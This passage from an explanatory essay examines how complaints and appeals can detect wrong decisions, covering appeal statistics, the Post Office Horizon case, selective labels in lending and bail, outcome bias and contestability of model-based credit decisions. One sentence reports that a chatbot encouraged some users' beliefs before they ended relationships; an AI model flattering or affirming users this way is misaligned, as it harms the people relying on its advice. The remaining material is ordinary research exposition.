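When one complaint in 101 is justified, a reviewer typically reads dozens of unfounded complaints between justified ones. Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches miss a target more often when it rarely appears, which is called the prevalence effect. For example, a baggage screener who almost never sees a weapon becomes more inclined to decide that a bag is clear.

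The effect may be weaker in a complaints office, because a reviewer has more time than a baggage screener and the complainant has already told her where to look. But even a modest effect would matter. Suppose that reviewers recognize 90% of justified complaints when half of all complaints are justified, and 60% when one in a hundred is. In the running example, people complain about half of the errors at every error rate, so reviewers would correct 45% of all errors at the highest rate and 30% at the lowest. Airports counter the problem by inserting images of fake weapons among the real bags, and a complaints office could mix in old files with known errors.

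Engineers who build alarms for computer break-ins face the same arithmetic in an extreme form. If a network records a million events a day and 20 of them belong to an attack, an alarm that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 will go off about 1,020 times, and 98% of those alarms will be false. Staff who have chased hundreds of false alarms may stop looking carefully. When attacks are this rare, engineers gain far more by cutting false alarms than by catching a few more attacks. A complaints office has less control over its false alarms because it can't adjust people's disappointment, but it can explain correct refusals well enough that fewer people contest them.

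### How often appeals succeed

Many of today's appeals succeed, whereas almost all would fail if the bottom row of the example described them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans under Medicare, the US federal health insurance program mainly for older people. These plans require the insurer's advance approval for some treatments. In 2024 insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. People appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those in full or in part.

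These figures don't determine the error rate among refusals. The reversals amount to about 380,000, or 9% of all refusals. If every reversal corrected an error and every unappealed refusal was right, the error rate would be 9%. If unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, it would be 81%.

The truth probably lies between the two, because people choose whether to appeal, and a patient is more likely to do so if her doctor thinks the refusal was a mistake. There is some sign of this in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. In 2022 people appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. For ambulance transport they appealed 19.6%, and 26.3% succeeded. But Kaiser Foundation Health Plan doesn't fit this pattern. Its members appealed least often among the private insurers, at 1.6%, and also won least often, at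 51.0%.

A reversal also does not prove that the original decision was an error. KFF notes that a request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The insurer may then have judged the original file correctly, and the appeal succeeded because someone sent in the missing documents. An insurer might also reverse a refusal because arguing would cost more than paying. A refusal that the insurer upholds may still be wrong, since the insurer hears these appeals itself.

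The formula shows how such a high success rate fits with the pessimistic example. If 20% of refusals are wrong and every reversal corrects an error, KFF's figures imply a coverage of about 46% and a background complaint rate of 2.8%. If the insurers cut their error rate to 0.2% and people went on appealing as before, precision would fall from 81% to about 3%. Patients and doctors might learn that appeals rarely succeed and file fewer hopeless ones, which would make the fall smaller, but they might also give up on some justified appeals. Today's success rates mostly suggest that insurers still refuse many requests they would approve on a second look.

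European social media users can contest moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, first with the platform and then with an independent body. Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to a European Commission count dated February 17, 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which it could review the content. In the remaining 72% of its decisions, the platform never sent the content, so the body found for the user by default. Counting every ruling in a user's favor gives a success rate of 88%, but most of those rulings were defaults, which don't show whether the platform had made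 a mistake. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* adds that the European bodies started at different times and report on different periods, so their totals are hard to compare.

Appeals Centre Europe hears from people who want their own posts restored and from people who want someone else's post removed, a group missing from Prendergast's examples. It sided with the complainant in 52% of cases about removed content and 63% of cases about content the platform had left up. The people attacked in a hateful post will complain if it stays online, even though the person who posted it won't. Errors in a person's favor therefore come to light more easily when they hurt somebody else who can see them.

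### The rarity argument in court

An English court heard the argument that a single complaint is weak evidence when millions of other decisions are sound. From 2000, the Post Office used Horizon, an ordinary accounting system, not AI, that the company Fujitsu supplied and maintained. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to pay the Post Office when Horizon recorded more cash or stock than they had. Hundreds of them sued, and many blamed Horizon for the shortfalls. The 2019 judgment in the case, *Bates v Post Office*, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), dealt with whether the software was reliable.

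Robert Worden, the Post Office's IT expert, tried to calculate the chance that Horizon had caused a given shortfall. Over 19 years, an average of 13,560 branches had produced about 3 million monthly accounts. The claimants' branches were smaller than average and handled about 0.37 times as many transactions, so he assumed they were proportionally less exposed to faults and divided the 3 million by 0.37, which gave about 8 million. He then considered a fault that had occurred 16 times, with an average loss of £1,000. The chance that it had affected a particular claimant's branch in a particular month was 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million. For even a one-in-ten chance of such a loss, Horizon would have needed 50,000 different faults of that kind, since 50,000 × 16 / 8,000,000 = 0.1. Experts had found only a handful, and Worden concluded that the claimants could not credibly blame the software.

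The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, called this method "wholly flawed". He mainly objected that Worden had treated the claimants as a random sample of subpostmasters, when they had selected themselves because they believed that faults had affected their accounts.

In the running example, the error rate is the share of *adverse* decisions that are wrong, but Worden divided by all monthly accounts, including the great majority that nobody disputed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3,000 of the 3 million accounts showed a shortfall that the subpostmaster could not explain, and that faults had caused 300 of them. Faults would then have affected only one account in 10,000 but caused one in ten of the unexplained shortfalls. If half of the people whose shortfalls came from faults complained, and one in twenty of the rest, 53% of the complaints would be justified, as in the top row of the table.

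Under cross-examination, Worden resisted the point about selection. He replied that the claimants had come forward years after their losses, so their coming forward could not have caused Horizon to "rain bugs on them". The mathematician Jeremy Dawson answers in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again* that causation is beside the point. If someone with poor eyesight picks out the coins he thinks landed heads, picking them up does not change how they fell, but nobody would still put the chance of heads at 50% for those coins. Dawson also compares Worden's method to arguing that a murder defendant must be innocent because murder is rare.

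The judge found other flaws in the calculation. Worden assumed that faults affected branches at random, but the Dalmellington bug seems to have affected only branches with an outreach service, and another bug affected only foreign currency transactions. His argument was also circular, because it relied on Horizon's good record in service, which was what the court had to examine. He also assumed that people had already found all the faults. The Dalmellington bug had probably been in the system for five years before anyone found it, and to an outsider its effects looked like a subpostmaster's mistake. The Post Office corrected 114 of the 118 recorded cases, but one branch's accounts were wrong by about £25,000 until it did.

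The judge also thought that Fujitsu regularly recorded "user error" as a catch-all explanation and rarely ruled it out. A company that does this will count many justified complaints as unfounded, so its records will make faults look rarer than they are. Worden's low count of known faults rested partly on those records. An organization that dismisses complaints because it thinks errors are rare can therefore end up with an estimate of *e* that depends on the dismissals.

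LexisNexis' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reported that the court found many problems with Horizon and ruled in favor of the subpostmasters. An appendix to the judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years they occurred.

Mr Justice Fraser rejected Worden's assumptions and wrote that he would not have allowed a statistician to give evidence on these questions at all, because detailed technical records were available. He said a court should settle a disputed account by looking at what happened in that branch in that month, weighing the evidence for and against a fault, and deciding the likely cause. Precision can help an agency decide how many reviewers to hire, and it gives a reviewer a reasonable starting point before she opens a file, but the records should count for far more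 once she has them. If she rejects every complaint because 99 out of 100 are unfounded, she will be right 99 times out of 100 but will never correct an error.

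## When nobody can see what the other decision would have led to

The subpostmasters' disputes were about whether a fault in Horizon had caused a particular shortfall. That was a question about something that had already happened, so Mr Justice Fraser could point to the records. But when a bank refuses a loan, the dispute is about whether the applicant would have repaid it, and no record can show that because she never received the money.

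### The missing outcome

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Each applicant has two of them: Y(1), which is what happens if the bank approves her, and Y(0), which is what happens if it refuses. Write D = 1 for an approval and D = 0 for a refusal. The bank then observes

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0)

Whichever value D takes, one of the two terms drops out, so nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same person. The unseen one is the counterfactual outcome. Saying that a refusal was factually wrong is a claim about Y(1) for a person whose D is 0.

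In lending, Y(1) is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would default. Y(0) is always 0 because an applicant who gets no loan has nothing to repay, so the formula becomes Y = D × Y(1). A zero in the bank's data can mean that the borrower defaulted or that the bank never made the loan.

The missing outcome may not exist. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for two cases: either everyone has an outcome and the decision hides it, or the outcome exists only if the decision maker accepts the person. If a defendant has already booked a flight out of the country, what he would do if released is arguably settled, even if the judge detains him. But if a university rejects a student, her exam results there would have depended on teachers she will never meet, so perhaps there is only a range of results she might have had. In that case nobody could say for certain, even in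 principle, that the rejection was wrong in fact.

### A lender that reads the evidence perfectly

Suppose a lender is well calibrated, so that about 70% of the applicants it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for every other figure. It refuses everyone whose chance is below 80%, and the people it refuses have an average chance of 60%. Out of 1,000 people refused, about 600 would have repaid, though no refusal was wrong on the evidence.

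All 1,000 applicants get the same letter and have the same grievance. The 600 who would have repaid cannot prove it, and most of the other 400 sincerely believe that they would have repaid too. In the earlier formula, *s*/*f* is about 1, so the reviewer cannot tell from a complaint which group its author belongs to. Precision is 60% if a refusal that is wrong in fact counts as an error, and zero if only a refusal that is wrong on the evidence does. The same complaints could therefore count as many errors or none. The lender can't uphold them all, because 40% of the new loans would go bad.

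An applicant may know something the lender doesn't, such as that she has just signed a contract for a better job. If she sends in the contract, the reviewer can raise her estimated chance of repaying to 85% and approve the loan. But the reviewer would then be approving it because of the contract, and the earlier denial would only have prompted her to send it.

Now suppose a more capable model can better distinguish among the 1,000 applicants. It correctly gives half of them a 90% chance of repaying and the other half a 30% chance. The lender approves the first 500, of whom 450 repay, and refuses the rest, of whom 150 would have repaid. Wrongful refusals, counted by who would have repaid, have fallen from 600 to 150. This is a great improvement, but the 150 are no better able to prove they would have repaid than the 600 were.

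### Mistakes that stay hidden

The lender's figure of 60% is a forecast about people it has never lent to. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, a label is the known answer used to train or test a model. Labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which of them exist. In US bail hearings, for instance, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for his trial at home or in jail, and the court learns whether he would come back for his hearing only if she releases him.

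Doctors have for decades called a version of this problem verification bias. They usually order the definitive test only for patients they suspect of having a disease, so estimates of how well they diagnose it can be wrong for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related emergencies from electrocardiograms, traces the statistical treatment of this bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

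A lender that ignores the problem may be overconfident. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers who evaluated credit models on approved applicants got a systematically misleading picture of the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Retraining can make this worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of person, and all of them turn out well. Retraining the model on those people alone makes it as confident as the setup allows, because its training data include no bad outcomes.

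The two kinds of mistake also put unequal pressure on the person who decides. A lender sees when a borrower who should have been refused defaults, and a defendant who commits a robbery while on bail may make the news. A jailed defendant who would have come to every hearing has no way to show it. Prendergast's caseworkers had reason to approve when in doubt, while bail judges and lenders have reason to refuse. If an organization judges its software by the failures it can see, it will probably make the software stricter than it should be. Complaints from refused applicants do little to correct this, because none of them can show what would have happened if they had been approved.

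### Which decisions anyone can check

Some decisions are about past facts, such as whether a student cheated. A student accused by her university knows whether she did, and she may have drafts, notes or a file history that show her at work. Such evidence may not convince anyone, but it can exist, as it did for the subpostmasters.

Decisions that rest on predictions are harder to check. If a bank makes a loan, it will eventually learn whether the loan was a mistake, but if it refuses, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

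A patient who gets one treatment cannot see whether another would have been better. If her back still hurts a year after surgery, she has seen Y(1), but to know whether surgery was a mistake she would also need Y(0), how her back would have been after a year of physiotherapy. Researchers can compare groups, because many patients get each treatment. They often can't do this for long-run plans. A town that builds a ring road will not find out how it would have fared with a tram, and no other town is similar enough to serve as a comparison.

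AI is moving into the middle of this range. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, writes that AI systems have become flexible enough to fit into decisions in criminal justice, healthcare and finance, as well as personal administrative tasks. D'Amour works at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, and he describes what is feasible without measuring how many organizations do it. Still, decisions in the fields he lists are largely predictions and choices between treatments. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* mentions similar cases, including loans, school admissions, hiring and bail.

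Some of the hardest examples come from medicine. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody learns whether he would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about models that predict neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. Personal advice can be more like a long-run plan. Some of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied ended relationships after the chatbot had encouraged their beliefs, and they cannot find out how those relationships would have gone.

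None of this measures how the mix of decisions is changing. But if AI mostly takes over predictions and treatment choices, then in a growing share of its decisions a complainant will be unable to point to the better result she missed. Complaints should remain useful in disputes about past facts, because more advanced software does not make those facts harder to establish.

### Bad luck and blame

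People readily treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, which psychologists call outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this with medical cases in 1988, though their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of its cases with 692 people online. In this case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He has the operation. Some participants read that it succeeded and others that it failed, then rated the decision to go ahead from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct).

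Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although the odds were the same. When the physician had made the decision instead of the patient, the average after a failure was 0.45. The 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count in judging a decision still gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, but that group is too small for a precise estimate. The experiment also used a single case, and nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it is unclear whether failure lowered the ratings or success raised them.

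A reviewer may learn something from a bad outcome even when she doesn't know what the odds were. Suppose that 1% of a hospital's operations are reckless and carry twice the normal 8% risk of death. When a patient dies, the chance that his operation was reckless rises from 1% to about 2%. That is a reason to review the case, but hardly to blame the surgeon. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which proposes a way to assess the decisions of large language models, treats outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions.

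As a system improves, a larger share of its remaining bad outcomes comes from bad luck. Suppose a bank approves 10,000 loans, and its model has misread the evidence for 1,000 of them. Half of those borrowers default, as do 5% of the 9,000 whom the model assessed correctly. Of the 950 defaults, 500, or 53%, follow a misjudgment. If a better model misreads only 100 applications, and the default rates stay the same, there are 545 defaults, and only 50 of them, or 9%, follow a misjudgment. A borrower who defaults and complains that the bank should never have lent to her now has a much weaker case, though her debt harms her just as much.

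Whether a bad outcome was bad luck also depends on what the system could have known. A default that nobody could have foreseen from three years of accounts might be foreseeable from daily bank transactions, so some outcomes that would be bad luck with limited data are avoidable errors with richer data. To classify a bad outcome, a reviewer has to know what information was available to the system and what a good reader would have concluded from it, and the complainant usually knows neither.

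### Lending to people at random

A lender can test its refusals by approving some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it is about to refuse 10,000 applicants but lends to 500 of them, chosen at random. If 300 repay, it can estimate that about 60% of all 10,000 would have repaid, give or take four percentage points. The other 200 default, which costs the lender money and hurts those borrowers.

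The experiment can also show where the model misread the evidence. Suppose 100 of the 500 are self-employed, and 92 of them repay, though the model gave them an average chance of 60%. The model's overall average was right, but its estimate for the self-employed was far too low. Since the lender approves anyone with a chance of 80% or more, it has been refusing many self-employed people it should have approved on the evidence. The lender could not have told these refusals from the sound ones using complaints from the 10,000.

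A lender can sample some applicants more often than others. When only some outcomes are observed, the data fit a range of possible risks. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a statistical paper on the risk of large losses, calculates how much each kind of new observation would narrow that range for a fixed model and threshold, then ranks the options by what they gain for their cost. A bank following the same idea would make more of its random loans where the amounts are small and where it knows least about the applicants.

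Randomization is easiest to defend when nobody knows which option is better, which is why doctors accept clinical trials. A trial of surgery against physiotherapy estimates the average outcome the whole group would have under each treatment, even though each patient's outcome is seen under only one. But a court could hardly release defendants by lottery when its judges believe they are dangerous.

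### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts assign cases to judges largely at random, and some judges are stricter than others, so their decisions resemble an experiment. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method they call contraction, which compares an algorithm with human decision makers without guessing at any missing outcome.

In an invented example, a lenient judge hears 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 270 fail by missing a hearing or getting arrested again. A strict judge hears another 1,000 and releases 800, of whom 240 fail. To test an algorithm at the strict judge's release rate, a researcher starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The algorithm picks the 100 it considers riskiest, and the researcher treats them as detained. If 60 of those 100 failed, so did 210 of the other 800. The algorithm would then have released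 as many people as the strict judge, with 30 fewer failures.

The algorithm has also detained 30 fewer people who would have caused no trouble. Because the cases were assigned at random, each group of 1,000 should contain about the same number of people who would get into trouble if released. Both options detain 200 people, so if the algorithm releases 30 fewer of those who would get into trouble, it must detain 30 more of them and 30 fewer of the others.

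Contraction doesn't measure the total number of wrongful detentions. The lenient judge detained 100 people, and anywhere from none to all of them might have got into trouble if released. The strict judge's wrongful detentions therefore number between 70 and 170, and the algorithm's between 40 and 140. The method cannot test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. It also assumes the algorithm would have detained the same 100 people as that judge, which may not be true.

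*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic. It says that Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Jon Kleinberg and others in a 2018 study, used the method to show that algorithms can do better than some judges at reducing reoffending.

### Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates the rate of misconduct, meaning missing court or being arrested again, that would occur if all defendants were released. If a "supremely lenient" judge released nearly everyone and her cases were assigned by chance, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the paper plots the share of defendants that each of 268 New York City judges released against the misconduct rate among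 those released. It then fits lines and curves through the points and extends them to a release rate of 100%. The data cover 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Misconduct among those released | 27% | 33% |
| Misconduct if everyone were released: possible range | 20–44% | 23–54% |
| Misconduct if everyone were released: estimates | 32–35% | 39–44% |
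| Detained people who would have caused no trouble | 39–51% | 33–47% |

The bottom row is calculated from the others. Out of 1,000 white defendants, judges released 767, of whom 204 got into trouble, and detained 233. If all 233 had been released, the rate for everyone would be 20.4% if none of them got into trouble and 43.7% if all of them did. At the highest estimate, 34.6%, 142 of the 233 would have got into trouble and 91, or 39% of the people detained, would not. At the lower estimates, that share is about half.

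These figures depend on how well the line holds beyond the release rates of actual judges. Arnold and colleagues tested this by applying the same procedure to predicted misconduct, which they could also calculate for detained defendants, and their extended lines came close to the true averages. Even without a line, using judges who release 90% of defendants instead of 80% halves the possible range.

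The estimates also count rearrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, whereas New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come to court. The share of detained people who would have come to every hearing is therefore at least as high as the bottom row suggests. This does not show that judges misread the evidence in those cases. Like the calibrated lender, a judge may sensibly detain ten people even if four of them would have caused no trouble.

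Arnold and colleagues built the method to measure discrimination. Among defendants who came before the same court in the same period, judges' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. At least 4.2 points of that gap remained when the researchers compared people with the same potential for misconduct, and no detained defendant could have learned this from his own hearing.

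### Filling the gap with guesses

Less demanding methods replace the missing outcomes with predictions or opinions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes using a second model to predict how rejected people would have done. That model still has to learn from people someone accepted. The usual remedy gives more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones, but it fails if nobody like them was ever accepted. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail in this setting even when the data contain everything relevant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a judge may see things the records leave out, such as a defendant's manner in court.

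De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' agreement instead. If several experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the researchers assume that the outcome would have been bad. This may be sensible in medicine, where experienced doctors agree for good reasons. In lending, it would count everyone whom all banks refuse as a defaulter, including people refused because of a shared prejudice. Those applicants most need some other evidence. The work on neurological recovery asks experts to guess what would have happened to each patient whose outcome is uncertain, and scores models on those patients separately from patients with known outcomes. It describes the guesses as imperfect but clinically meaningful.

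A more capable AI could better guess how the other decision would have turned out. Liang and colleagues used a model to simulate the outcome of a purchase, and a reviewer could use a strong model to estimate how a refused loan would have gone. The model may catch a refusal that was wrong on the evidence if it uses the applicant's file better than the lender did, but if the lender already made the best possible use of the file, the model's estimate will be 60% again.

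### One applicant's complaint

Suppose the lender has run its random trial, and a woman it refused asks for a review. She was not among the 500, so the reviewer knows that about 60% of the people the lender refuses would have repaid, but not whether she would have. The trial revealed Y(1) only for the people who received loans, and they no longer have a refusal to complain about. A detained defendant in New York faces the same problem. He can cite an estimate that a third to a half of the people in his situation would have caused no trouble, but the same estimate applies to everyone else his judge detained.

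Estimates like these can justify changing the rule. The lender might lower its threshold to 70%, or a court might decide that it detains too many people for the trouble it prevents. The estimates help an individual most when they show that evidence was misread for a group she belongs to. If the woman is self-employed, she can argue that her chance of repaying was nearer 92% than 60%, and that the lender's own threshold therefore entitled her to the loan. She can make this argument only if the lender has published the results of its trial, and even then she cannot show that she would have repaid.

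## When the complainant can only say that something is wrong

A refused borrower cannot show that she would have repaid, but she may be able to show that the lender misread the evidence if she knows more than the fact that she was refused. A reviewer who knows only that someone thinks a decision is wrong has to search the whole file, and the software behind the decision, without knowing what to look for.

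A complaint is much easier to settle if it contains something the reviewer can check. The borrower can dispute a fact, such as an income the lender recorded as 14,000 when her payslips add up to 41,000. She can name a rule the lender broke, such as a law against considering her nationality. Or she can describe a fault the reviewer can reproduce, such as two identical applications that received different answers. The Horizon claimants struggled to do any of this while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the software's records.

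### Defining a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues put the difference between wrong in fact and wrong on the evidence into symbols. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The factually correct decision is then simply *y*. The lender cannot see *y*, so it uses her details *x*, such as her income and debts. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with those details repays, and let *t* be the lender's threshold. The correct decision on the evidence is

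1 (approve) if *p*(*x*) > *t*, and 0 (refuse) otherwise

The lender doesn't know *p* either. It has a model's estimate, *q*, and the details in its own records, *r*, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is

1 if *q*(*r*) > *t*, and 0 otherwise

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from *y*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the correct decision on the evidence. The lender uses the model's estimate *q* in place of *p* and the records *r* in place of *x*, so a decision can be wrong on the evidence because either the estimate or the records are wrong. The borrower has to find signs of either error. Freiesleben and colleagues judge the lender's decisions by its own goals and threshold, so a borrower who thinks the threshold is too strict needs a different argument.

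### Why explanations of a model fall short

Many researchers expect explanations of a model's behavior to help people contest its decisions, because an explanation that conflicts with common sense may point to a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 German loan records. They trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and let it grow as deep as it could. It classified 68% of the test cases correctly, but approving everyone would have scored slightly better, since 70% of the borrowers were good risks. The tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382.

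A counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, reveals this oddity. Two such similar applications should get the same answer, and if anything the larger loan is harder to repay. The applicant can fairly conclude that the tree is wrong about one of the two amounts, but she can't tell whether the lender should have approved her or should refuse both.

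Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "somewhere contestable" if the model wrongly decides at least one case close to the person's own. They prove that a conflict between a counterfactual and a correct rule of thumb establishes this, but they also construct a case where it establishes nothing more. In that case, the only input is the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the correct threshold for a loan is 0.5. The faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and learns that someone just above 0.25 would get a loan. The refusal is correct, and the model's mistake is approving the other person.

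LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), another popular method, runs the model on many invented applicants who resemble the real one and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. Each weight indicates whether a detail pushed the estimate up or down. For the German applicant, the loan amount had a positive weight, as if borrowing more made her a safer risk. If the formula fits the model closely enough, a weight with the wrong sign proves that some nearby estimate is inaccurate, but the decisions may all be right. In the constructed case, an applicant at 0.6 gets an estimate of 80% instead of 60%, and the estimate falls as her true chance rises. The lender still correctly approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her.

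A method called Anchors looks for conditions that nearly guarantee the model's decision for similar people, such as a low checking-account balance combined with a loan of more than 31 months. These conditions may clash with a rule that a refused applicant believes in, for instance that ample savings are reason enough to approve a long loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a clash can reveal a wrong decision about someone similar to her. If the rule were correct and she met its conditions herself, her own refusal would be wrong too, but the rule alone would prove that, without the anchor. Few rules are that reliable, since heavy debts or an unstable job can outweigh even a very high salary.

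Almost every model is wrong somewhere, so these conflicts give a lender little reason to reverse a particular decision. Common sense can also mislead. A lender may rightly treat an otherwise similar 17-year-old and 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a contract.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Its model estimates a woman's chance at 72%, so the lender refuses her. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could require the lender, by its own standards, to reverse the refusal: incorrect details, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and relevant facts that the model did not take into account.

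Her credit history might list the same car loan twice, making her debts look larger than they are. If she can prove this, and the model gives her 86% once the lender deletes the duplicate, the refusal was wrong on the evidence. This assumes that the model is accurate, which the lender can hardly deny while relying on it. If the corrected figure is only 77%, the file was wrong but the refusal stands. She can find out whether the error changed the decision only if the lender shows her the file and reruns the model with her correction, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders do both.

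Now suppose that her file is accurate. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. This is called predictive multiplicity. The lender trains 100 such models, of which 35 approve her and 65 refuse. If the evidence supports approval, 65 models are wrong, and if it supports refusal, 35 are. So if the lender picks one of them at random,

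chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the two shares = 35%

This gives her a weaker argument than the duplicate loan does. The 35% describes how often the lender's way of choosing a model would misjudge someone like her, and doesn't prove that it did so this time. The method can also miss errors entirely, because if all 100 models learned from the same flawed records, they may all give the same wrong answer, and the lower bound is then zero.

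Finally, she may know something that the model never considered. Suppose it counted a drop in her income against her but had no way to record the reason, which was six months of unpaid leave to care for her father. Her latest payslips show that she is back on her old salary, so the reviewer may conclude that her real chance is 88%. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. They also offer a proof that a decision maker that uses its information perfectly will not, on average, make more factual mistakes after considering further details.

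The proof works for a threshold of 50% but can fail for a stricter one. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 1,000 applicants each have an 85% chance. The lender approves them all, and 150 default. Now suppose a new detail shows that half of them have a 95% chance and the other half 75%. The lender refuses the second half, although 375 of them would have repaid, and 25 of the first half default, so it makes 400 mistakes instead of 150. It is still better off by its own standard, because an 80% threshold implies that one default costs as much as four missed good loans. Taking more evidence into account can therefore lead to more wrongful refusals even though it serves the lender's aims.

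The woman's payslips also require more judgment than the duplicate loan. The lender has no model that includes the reason for her drop in income, so it can't simply rerun the calculation. She has to persuade someone that the leave explains the drop, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to lead to a negotiation. They assume the lender wants to get her case right, and they leave open who should supply the evidence or mediate if the lender would rather not reopen the case.

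### Errors that people can find in their own files

People can find errors such as a duplicate loan without understanding the model. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied how often credit reports contain such errors. These reports list a person's debts and payment history, and lenders use them to calculate credit scores. The FTC selected 1,001 people at random, and their demographics and credit scores matched those of the general public. A research associate helped them review 2,968 reports from the three national credit bureaus, and the FTC encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their credit standing. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, recalculated the scores, and the researchers compared the reports before and after the disputes.

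| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reported an error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Had an error corrected by a credit bureau after a dispute | About 20% |
| Saw a score change as a result | Slightly more than 10% |
| Saw a score change by more than 25 points | About 5% |
| Saw a score change by more than 100 points | 0.4% |

About 20% of those who identified errors, or roughly 5% of all participants, moved into a better risk category. These people might have been paying too much for a car loan or insurance. Four out of five people who filed a dispute got some change to their report, a far higher share than we would expect if most had been mistaken.

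The participants had help and were looking for mistakes, so people who check their reports alone will probably find fewer. The study also can't give a total error rate, because participants may have missed errors and had little reason to dispute those in their favor. But when a company refuses someone credit or a job because of a credit report, US law requires it to tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute it, according to FTC testimony to the Senate.

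The bureaus generally passed disputes to the lender or debt collector that had supplied the information. At the time of the study, they typically reduced a consumer's explanation to a two- or three-digit code, sometimes with a line of text, and left out the documents she had sent. A letter saying that a debt belonged to an ex-husband, with the divorce decree attached, might arrive as a code meaning "not hers". The lender could then confirm that its own records listed her name and treat the dispute as resolved. In a follow-up study by the FTC, some people still believed that at least one disputed item was inaccurate.

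Whether a debt is hers doesn't depend on how complex the scoring model is, so people will still be able to find errors like this as models improve. But a person can read three credit reports much more easily than ten years of bank transactions. A model may also rely on something it has inferred, such as that she is likely to move soon, and she has no document to disprove that.

### Enough to start a review

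Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should reverse a decision. A complainant may need much less evidence to get a decision reviewed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the information needed to overturn a decision from the information needed to start a review. They adopt the second, lower standard, which requires information that indicates a serious possibility of error.

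Counterfactual explanations are more useful by this standard. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, whom the employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Programs that generate these explanations usually report the smallest change, which here might be the extra year, but only the explanation about race gives him grounds for complaint. This case doesn't contradict the proofs about nearby errors, because Kenji can point to a rule against racial discrimination and doesn't have to show that the employer misjudged his ability.

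But he needs the right counterfactual, and the employer has a reason to withhold it. Huang and Grote also point out that checking one attribute at a time is not enough. A model may reject a woman of color who would still have failed as a white woman or as a man of color, but would have succeeded as a white man. Three yes-or-no attributes give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

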